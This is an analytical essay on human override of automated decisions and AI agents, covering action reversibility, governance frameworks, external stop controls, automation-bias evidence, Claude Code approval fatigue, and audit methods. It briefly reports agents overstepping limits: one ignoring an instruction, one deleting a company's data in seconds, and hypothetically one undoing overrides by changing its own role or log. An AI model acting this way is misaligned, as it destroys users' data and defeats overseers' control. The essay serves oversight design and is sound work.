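Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day, of which 340 are reversible, 50 are reversible with extra work or expense, and 10 are irreversible. If a person spends one minute on each approval, checking every action takes nearly seven hours, and the person will soon stop reading the requests. Checking only the 10 irreversible actions takes ten minutes.

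How reversible an action is can depend on timing and on whom it affects. A deleted file is easy to restore during its 30 days in a recovery folder, but may be permanently lost after that. A locked account is technically easy to unlock, but if it belongs to a nurse who needs a patient's allergy record, an hour may be too long to wait. The operator therefore has to classify each action by its effects in that workplace rather than by its name in the software.

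Operators can also move actions into a safer category by delaying them, as Railway did with deletions. An email service, for example, could hold an agent's messages for ten minutes before sending them. The delay is usually a minor inconvenience, and it gives users a real chance to intervene, which an approval box alone may not do if they click it out of habit.

### What governance frameworks ask for

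Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, comes closest to this approach. This voluntary guidance for organisations that use agents treats the reversibility of an agent's actions as one factor in assessing risk. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data to what the task needs and to have a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline. It also advises them to require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action, but notes that people who receive too many approval requests may stop paying attention.

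The UK's data protection regulator published an exploratory report on AI agents in January 2026, in which it stressed that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data. It has not yet issued detailed guidance for operators, as its request for evidence closed in November. Its rules on human intervention already apply if an agent makes a significant decision about someone.

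In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. A related paper sought comments on how organisations should identify agents, authorise them and record their actions. It imposed no duties, but standards on these points would make revocation much more reliable. The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents, so an agent will have to meet Article 14's requirements for human oversight only if its use is high-risk. Ordinary office assistants usually don't fall into that category.

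In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the more demanding proposal that an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He compares companies' AI models to powerful employees, who may, without being malicious, make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. Companies already limit such employees' privileges and log what they do.

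Nadella would place controls outside the model to limit what it can reach and do. This is a stronger safeguard than Microsoft's draft code, which would have its models accept shutdown. Outside controls still work if a model fails to follow an instruction, as Yue's agent did. His seven principles also include "tamper-proof human readable evidence" of every meaningful action, audits that don't depend on the model under review, and prompt disclosure to the people affected when something fails. The advice is good, though Microsoft sells security software of this kind and would benefit if companies followed it.

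Stopping an agent mid-task can leave a change half finished. Suppose an agent is moving an employee to another team by removing her old permissions and then adding new ones. If someone stops it between the two steps, she has no access. Database engineers solve this problem by grouping related changes so that either all take effect or none do. Where that isn't possible, the stop control should show which steps the agent has finished, so that a person can complete the change or reverse it.

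### One office agent and five actions

Suppose an accounting firm with 60 employees uses an agent to handle IT requests. A duty officer, who is a trained employee, can suspend the agent without asking anyone. One afternoon the agent makes five changes or disclosures that somebody questions.

| What the agent does | Who may override it | Ground | How fast | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the payroll file | The file's owner or the duty officer | The task didn't need the file | Block further reading at once | Delete the agent's copies; nobody can undo a disclosure |
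| Gives an intern a manager's role | The intern's manager or the duty officer | The role exceeds what the job needs | At once | Restore the old role from the log, then check what the intern did with the new one |
| Locks an accountant, Priya, out of her account | A security officer | The officer has confirmed her identity and found no sign of an intruder | Decision within an hour | Unlock the account, replace the password and extend any deadline she missed |
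| Deletes a former client's records | The duty officer can pause it; the records manager decides | The firm may still need the records | Before the 30-day recovery period ends | Restore them from the recovery folder or a separate backup |
| Gives an outside auditor access to a folder | The duty officer | No recorded approval, or reasonable doubt about who the auditor is | Within minutes | Withdraw access, check what the auditor downloaded and ask for its deletion |

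Reading a file can cause irreversible harm, even though it changes nothing and seems the safest of the five actions. If the agent includes employees' salaries in a reply to the wrong person, the firm can't take the information back, and under the GDPR it may have 72 hours to report a data breach to the regulator. A token that excludes the payroll folder is a better control here than a right to override.

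The agent should need approval before it gives an outsider access or permanently deletes anything. It also shouldn't be able to change its own role, erase its own log or unlock an account that the duty officer has locked, because it could then undo the override.

### Locking people out and letting them back in

In the table, removing access requires less evidence than restoring it. The duty officer can remove the auditor's access on a reasonable doubt, but the security officer can restore Priya's only after confirming who she is. This is the reverse of the rule for benefits and visas, where it made sense to have broader grounds for helping the affected person than for harming them. Applying that rule here would be dangerous, because the person asking the firm to unlock Priya's account may be impersonating her.

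Criminals do exploit people who have the power to restore access to accounts. In 2025, the consumer products company Clorox sued its IT contractor, Cognizant, over a 2023 cyberattack. Clorox alleges that a hacker phoned the help desk and got employees' passwords reset without any proof of the caller's identity, and it puts its losses at about US$380 million. Cognizant disputes its responsibility.

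The grounds for removing and restoring access differ because an intruder could cost the firm far more than a lockout. Suppose an hour's lockout costs €100 in lost work, and an intruder with Priya's account would do €100,000 of damage. If the chance of an intruder is one in a thousand, the expected damage is about €100, the same as the cost of the lockout. The firm should lock the account if the chance is any higher and unlock it only if the chance is lower. A slight suspicion is therefore enough to remove access, while restoring it requires near certainty that there is no intruder. Both decisions should still be quick, since the stricter ground for restoring access doesn't justify leaving Priya locked out until Monday.

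These figures would be very different for a courier. Suppose a platform suspects Luca of fraud that could cost it €600 in a day, and suspending him for that day would cost him €120. Suspension is then worthwhile only if the chance of fraud is above one in five. But because Luca bears the €120, the platform has a reason to ignore that loss and suspend him on much weaker evidence. A national law could correct this by requiring the platform to pay workers for the days they were suspended if it later clears them.

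## Testing whether an override works in practice

Requiring a human to approve every suspension of a courier's account helps only if that human notices the wrongful ones. Most rules on overrides assume that a person reviewing a computer's decision can tell when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption on job-centre clerks, child welfare staff, judges, recruiters and people who supervise AI agents, with mostly discouraging results.

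### Green's criticism and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. Some restrict decisions made solely by computer, but an agency can get around this by having someone click "approve". Others let officials depart from the computer's advice, but people often reject good advice and accept bad advice.

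The strictest policies call for "meaningful" oversight, but Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that this helps much either. In several experiments, explaining an algorithm's output made people trust the algorithm more, even when it was wrong. Training and explicit instructions to check the output don't eliminate automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer produces and stop looking for contrary evidence. This bias leads people to miss problems the system didn't flag and to follow wrong advice when the evidence against it is in front of them.

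Green's second criticism is that these policies make bad systems acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about an unreliable algorithm by pointing to the human who checks it, and can blame that human when something goes wrong. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, in sentencing. The court required written warnings about the tool and relied on judges' discretion to correct its errors. It also upheld the sentence in that case because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that if a score may only support a sentence the judge would have reached anyway, there is no reason to use it.

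Green would replace this reliance on individual overseers with "institutional oversight" in two stages. An agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human check works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. It would then have to publish the justification, and could use the algorithm only after public review and democratic approval. An agency that doesn't trust the algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

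One reply is that Green's evidence is mostly about how individuals think and too little about where they work. *How Context Matters*, a study of Polish job centres, argues that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology also affect how well frontline staff oversee a system. A commentary in The Parliament Magazine accepts that oversight often fails, but gives examples of it working and argues that the law should require tests of oversight.

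The legal scholar Johann Laux proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will make mistakes or have the wrong motives. His proposal, summarised in the European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), includes limited terms for overseers, decisions by more than one person, and publication of test results.

These replies accept Green's demand for evidence but dispute the assumption that the evidence will nearly always be bad. Green's procedure also has a practical gap, because it concentrates on the period before an agency adopts an algorithm. A check that works in the first month may fail two years later, when staff are busier and used to the program being right.

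### Clerks who almost never disagreed

Most of the detailed studies predate 2025 and concern simple scoring programs, so the software they describe is out of date, though the offices and their staff have probably changed less.

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups based on 24 pieces of information. The group determined what help a person could apply for, and the roughly 30% in the lowest group were offered very little. Clerks could change the program's result, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases.

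The clerks mostly lacked time to consider each result, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. EDPS adds that they had little training and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Clerks also had to give reasons only when they departed from the program's choice, which made it easier to agree with the program.

Misplaced trust in the computer doesn't fully explain this, since in an official evaluation 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Some clerks also influenced the result through the answers they entered, which wouldn't show up as an override. So the Polish case supports Green's conclusion that a formal power to override may do very little, but it also supports the reply that the workplace can be the reason.

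### Staff who noticed wrong scores

The best evidence on the other side comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scored each call from 1 to 20. The program marked a call for mandatory investigation if the predicted risk that a child would be placed outside the home was high enough, and staff then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

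A technical fault then caused the program to show some wrong scores, mostly because database queries returned zeros instead of data. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with those the program should have produced, using 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

Staff investigated 66% of all calls marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those the program had marked by mistake. They did better when scores were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others.

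These figures could also arise if staff had ignored the program and used their own judgement. But when the program arrived, the share investigated among calls that deserved a mandatory mark rose from 58% to 71%. Staff apparently used the scores without following them blindly.

The comparison treats the program's intended score as correct. That score could also be wrong about a child, but later events give it some support. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was lower than intended, and for only 15% of the rest.

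De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff heard the calls and could look up the original records, so the fault didn't affect everything they saw. The staff had also learned the job before the program existed. It is still unclear whether people hired later would do as well, which is important for any agency that has been automated for years.

The correction was only partial, since staff still investigated most of the calls that the program had wrongly marked as mandatory. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged them from overriding it, or they may have thought missing an abused child was much worse than making an unnecessary visit. Many of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the fault did less harm than it might have.

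### Judges and recruiters

American judges override algorithms much more often than Polish clerks did, but this hasn't generally led to better decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines bail judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The judges worked in one US city, and the data begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

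It is hard to tell whether a bail decision was right, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. "Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) develops statistical methods to deal with this problem. It finds that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

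The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, according to the working-paper version of *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. An agency that knew who its best overriders were could study how they work, or send them the difficult cases. But identifying them takes many decisions per person, since someone whose ten overrides turned out well may just have been lucky.

More public pressure on judges doesn't seem to improve their decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little.

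Recommendations can also change how risky a decision feels. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases where judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright attributes this to recommendations changing what judges risk by making certain decisions. Presumably, a judge can more easily defend releasing someone who reoffends if the algorithm recommended release.

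Discrimination is a harder test, because the overseer may share the program's bias or have a different one. In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one person from each of 12 pairs of real people for a job or a loan, and was paid according to how the chosen person had performed in an earlier task.

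Some participants got no AI advice. Others got advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, or from one that considered both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which kind of advice they were getting.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that participants were equally likely to follow either program. They followed neither very closely, choosing the recommended person only about 55% of the time even when the program's grades for the two people differed clearly. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

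Yet the discriminatory program changed the outcome. Without AI, participants favoured women, but with the discriminatory program they favoured men and disadvantaged Italians. The fair program removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. A program can therefore influence people even if they often disagree with it.

In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends providing this guidance, monitoring outcomes continuously, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance. A newer University of Washington experiment, described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, found that people choosing applicants to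 interview tended to reproduce the bias in simulated AI suggestions.

### Approving what an AI agent does

The newest data come from people who supervise AI agents. Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, writes and runs software on a user's computer. In manual mode, it needs the user's permission before running commands or changing files.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes before starting work. A plan probably gets more attention because it arrives once and describes the whole task, though users may also reject plans because they want changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes careless approvals to "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop reading what they approve.

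A 97% approval rate could be reasonable if 97% of the commands are safe. To find out whether people were paying attention, Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid software testers. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command, which wouldn't actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

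Anthropic was defending its decision to replace most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose than ordinary users because they weren't working on their own projects. But they knew someone was evaluating them and the commands were obviously dangerous, which should have made the test easier. They caught so few of the dangerous commands that more motivated users could catch several times as many and still miss half.

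The testers caught only six commands that the automated check missed. If a command had needed approval from both, the share blocked would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense if reviewers see few such requests and have time to read them, but the experiment doesn't test it.

Experienced users seem to supervise differently. In an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. Blockchain News reports that this share exceeded 40% among users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

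People overseeing an agent may have learned to watch for signs of trouble instead of approving each step, which is probably a better use of their attention. The interruption rate doesn't show whether they stepped in at the right moments, or before the agent had done any damage. Watching for trouble also wouldn't have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted its data in nine seconds.

### Waiting for complaints or checking every case

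How much an override achieves depends on which cases reach a human, as well as on how good the human is. An agency that makes 100,000 automated decisions a year, of which 5% are wrong, makes 5,000 errors. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

If the agency relies on complaints, and people contest a tenth of 5,000 wrong decisions, reviewers see 500 of them. If the reviewers fix 70% of those, they correct 350 errors and leave 4,650.

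Even reviewers who never made a mistake would correct only 500 errors. If clearer letters and an easier form persuaded people to contest 40% of the wrong decisions, the current reviewers would correct 1,400, even with their mistakes. An agency with a low complaint rate should therefore usually spend money on reaching people before spending more on training reviewers.

The agency could instead have staff check every decision before it takes effect. They would have less time for each case and no letter from the person pointing out the mistake, so they would correct only 20% of the wrong decisions. They would also change 1% of the right ones to wrong ones. The 100,000 checks would correct 1,000 errors and create 950, a net reduction of only 50. At three minutes each, the checks would take 5,000 hours.

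The spoil rate matters so much because there are far more right decisions to spoil than wrong ones to correct. If *N* is the number of decisions, *e* the share that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong results that staff correct, and *s* the share of right results that they spoil, the net gain is:

*N* × [*e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *s*]

With the figures above, checking every result creates more errors than it corrects once staff change more than about 1.05% of the right results to wrong ones. Checking also becomes less useful as the program improves. If only 2% of the program's results were wrong, the same staff would correct 400 errors and create 980. An agency that upgrades its software but keeps the old human check could therefore make more mistakes than it would without the check.

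Reviewing the decisions that people contest avoids most of this problem because those decisions are more likely to be wrong. If 500 people contest wrong decisions and 1,000 contest right ones, a third of the contested decisions are wrong, compared with 5% of all decisions. Even the hurried staff, who correct 20% of wrong decisions and spoil 1% of right ones, would fix 100 errors and create only 10.

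A third design sends staff only the doubtful cases. If 10,000 decisions look uncertain and contain 3,000 of the 5,000 errors, the same staff would correct 600 errors and make 70 correct decisions wrong, for a net gain of 530 with a tenth of the work. This depends on identifying doubtful cases correctly, and EDPS warns that systems often fail to detect cases they can't handle reliably. The agency would still need complaints to find errors in cases that looked routine.

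These totals count every error equally. If the corrected errors are mostly wrongful refusals of rent money and the new ones are small delays, checking everything may be worth the effort. If staff tend to turn correct approvals into refusals, checking everything could be much worse than it looks from the net gain of 50.

### Why the override rate proves little

Agencies often cite the share of decisions that staff change, because it is easy to count. A low rate may mean that the system is accurate, that staff aren't paying attention, that they are afraid to disagree, or that they have changed the inputs to get the result they want. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure doesn't show whether the police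 should have disagreed more often.

A high override rate is no better evidence than a low one that reviewers are catching errors. Suppose a program makes 100,000 decisions and 2% are wrong. A perfect reviewer would override those 2,000 decisions and correct every error. A reviewer who overrode 2,000 decisions at random would have the same 2% override rate, but would correct about 40 errors and create about 1,960.

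When staff always agree with a program, some regulators take this as a sign that the decisions are really automated. Constant agreement is a good reason to investigate, and whether the human involvement meets the legal test of being meaningful depends partly on what the investigation finds. But an agency that sets a minimum override rate gives staff a reason to change correct decisions.

### How to audit an override

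An auditor should begin by checking whether the override could work at all. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) cites research by Sterz and colleagues that identifies four conditions for this: a way to intervene, enough information, real freedom to disagree, and intentions that fit the role. The auditor can check these by looking at the authority, information, time and incentives that staff have.

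To test authority, the auditor should read the legal delegation and then ask an ordinary officer to override a test case. This can reveal that the override button requires a manager's password, or that the manager has told everyone not to use it. To test information, the auditor should check what the officer can see on screen. If the screen shows only the program's summary, the officer, unlike the Allegheny staff, can't find errors in the underlying records.

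Whether officers have enough time to review cases is mostly a matter of arithmetic. An officer with 240 cases in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. If reading a file takes five minutes, the officer can't check it properly, however well trained they are.

Incentives that discourage overrides are harder to see. To find them, the auditor should compare the work needed to accept a result with the work needed to reject one, look at performance targets, and ask what happened to the last few people who disagreed with the program. According to EDPS, targets that rewarded the number of debt notices during Robodebt discouraged staff from checking the notices properly.

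#### Planting known errors

The auditor next needs to find out what staff do with a wrong result. The most direct way is to add cases with known errors to their ordinary work. Airport security does this with software that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them.

Planted cases should look like real ones and include the kinds of error the program actually makes, such as a pay record that belongs to someone else, an outdated rule, or a lawful result that plainly doesn't suit the person. Staff should know that tests happen but not which cases are tests. The agency has to intercept the results before they trigger a payment or a letter, and it should use invented people so that tests don't delay anyone's real claim.

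Suppose the auditor plants 200 wrong results and staff catch 40. The catch rate is probably between 15% and 26%, which is precise enough to act on. The spoil rate is harder to measure because it is so small. If staff spoil 8 of 800 correct test cases, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 2%. Across the 95,000 right decisions in the earlier example, that is 475 to 1,900 new errors, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the check does more good than harm.

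Examining real overrides is more efficient. In that example, staff changed 1,950 decisions, 1,000 of them correctly. A panel of experienced officers could decide 400 of these cases without seeing what the program or the first officer had decided. The auditor could then estimate the share of correct overrides to within about five percentage points. The panel also needs to review a sample of decisions that staff left unchanged, or the auditor won't know how many errors staff missed.

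To measure automation bias, the auditor can randomly assign some cases to officers who record their decision before seeing the program's. If officers agree with the program's result much more often when they see it first, especially when it is wrong, the program is influencing them. In one study that EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, and their accuracy fell significantly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, even among experienced readers. Asking officers to decide first takes longer, but an agency could make it the normal procedure for its most serious decisions.

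#### What to measure

| Measure | How to obtain it | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Count changed decisions by officer, office and type of case | Big differences between offices with similar cases |
| Correctness of overrides | Have a panel decide a sample afresh | Around half or more of the changes are wrong |
| Catch rate | Plant known errors | It falls late in the day or as the workload rises |
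| Time to stop | Run an unannounced drill | Harmful decisions continue after the stop order |
| Time to restore | Follow reversed cases until the person has the money or access back | The record changes quickly but the payment doesn't |

A shutdown drill should start when the fault appears, not when someone reaches for the stop control. If staff take three days to notice a fault and four minutes to stop the system, a faster stop control won't help much. The auditor should record the time to notice and the time to stop separately. The drill can run on a copy of the system to avoid interrupting real payments.

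The auditor should report the longest times to restore as well as the average. Even if the average is four days, one family might have waited two months, as Mr D's did for his visa. The auditor should also ask some of the people affected whether the problem is over, because the agency's records may not show that a debt collector is still calling.

The auditor needs to compare all these measures across groups, because an overall figure may not show whether overrides affect them differently. Green cites studies in which judges made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score, while De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such widening of racial gaps in Allegheny. If 2% of claimants need an interpreter, a random sample of 500 cases will contain only about ten of them, so the auditor has to sample extra cases from small groups.

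#### After the audit

A poor result shouldn't automatically count against the officers, who may have had two minutes per case and a manager who disliked overrides. The agency should find out why they missed the errors, change the workload, screen or incentives, and run the test again. It also needs to retest after any major software change, and as the people who once decided cases without the software retire.

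Someone outside the team that runs the system should conduct the audit, and the agency should publish the results, including the catch rate. If staff still rely heavily on the system, the EDPS advises the operator to treat it as if it were operating on its own. The agency would then have to justify using the system based on the system's own error rate, without counting a human check that rarely catches errors.
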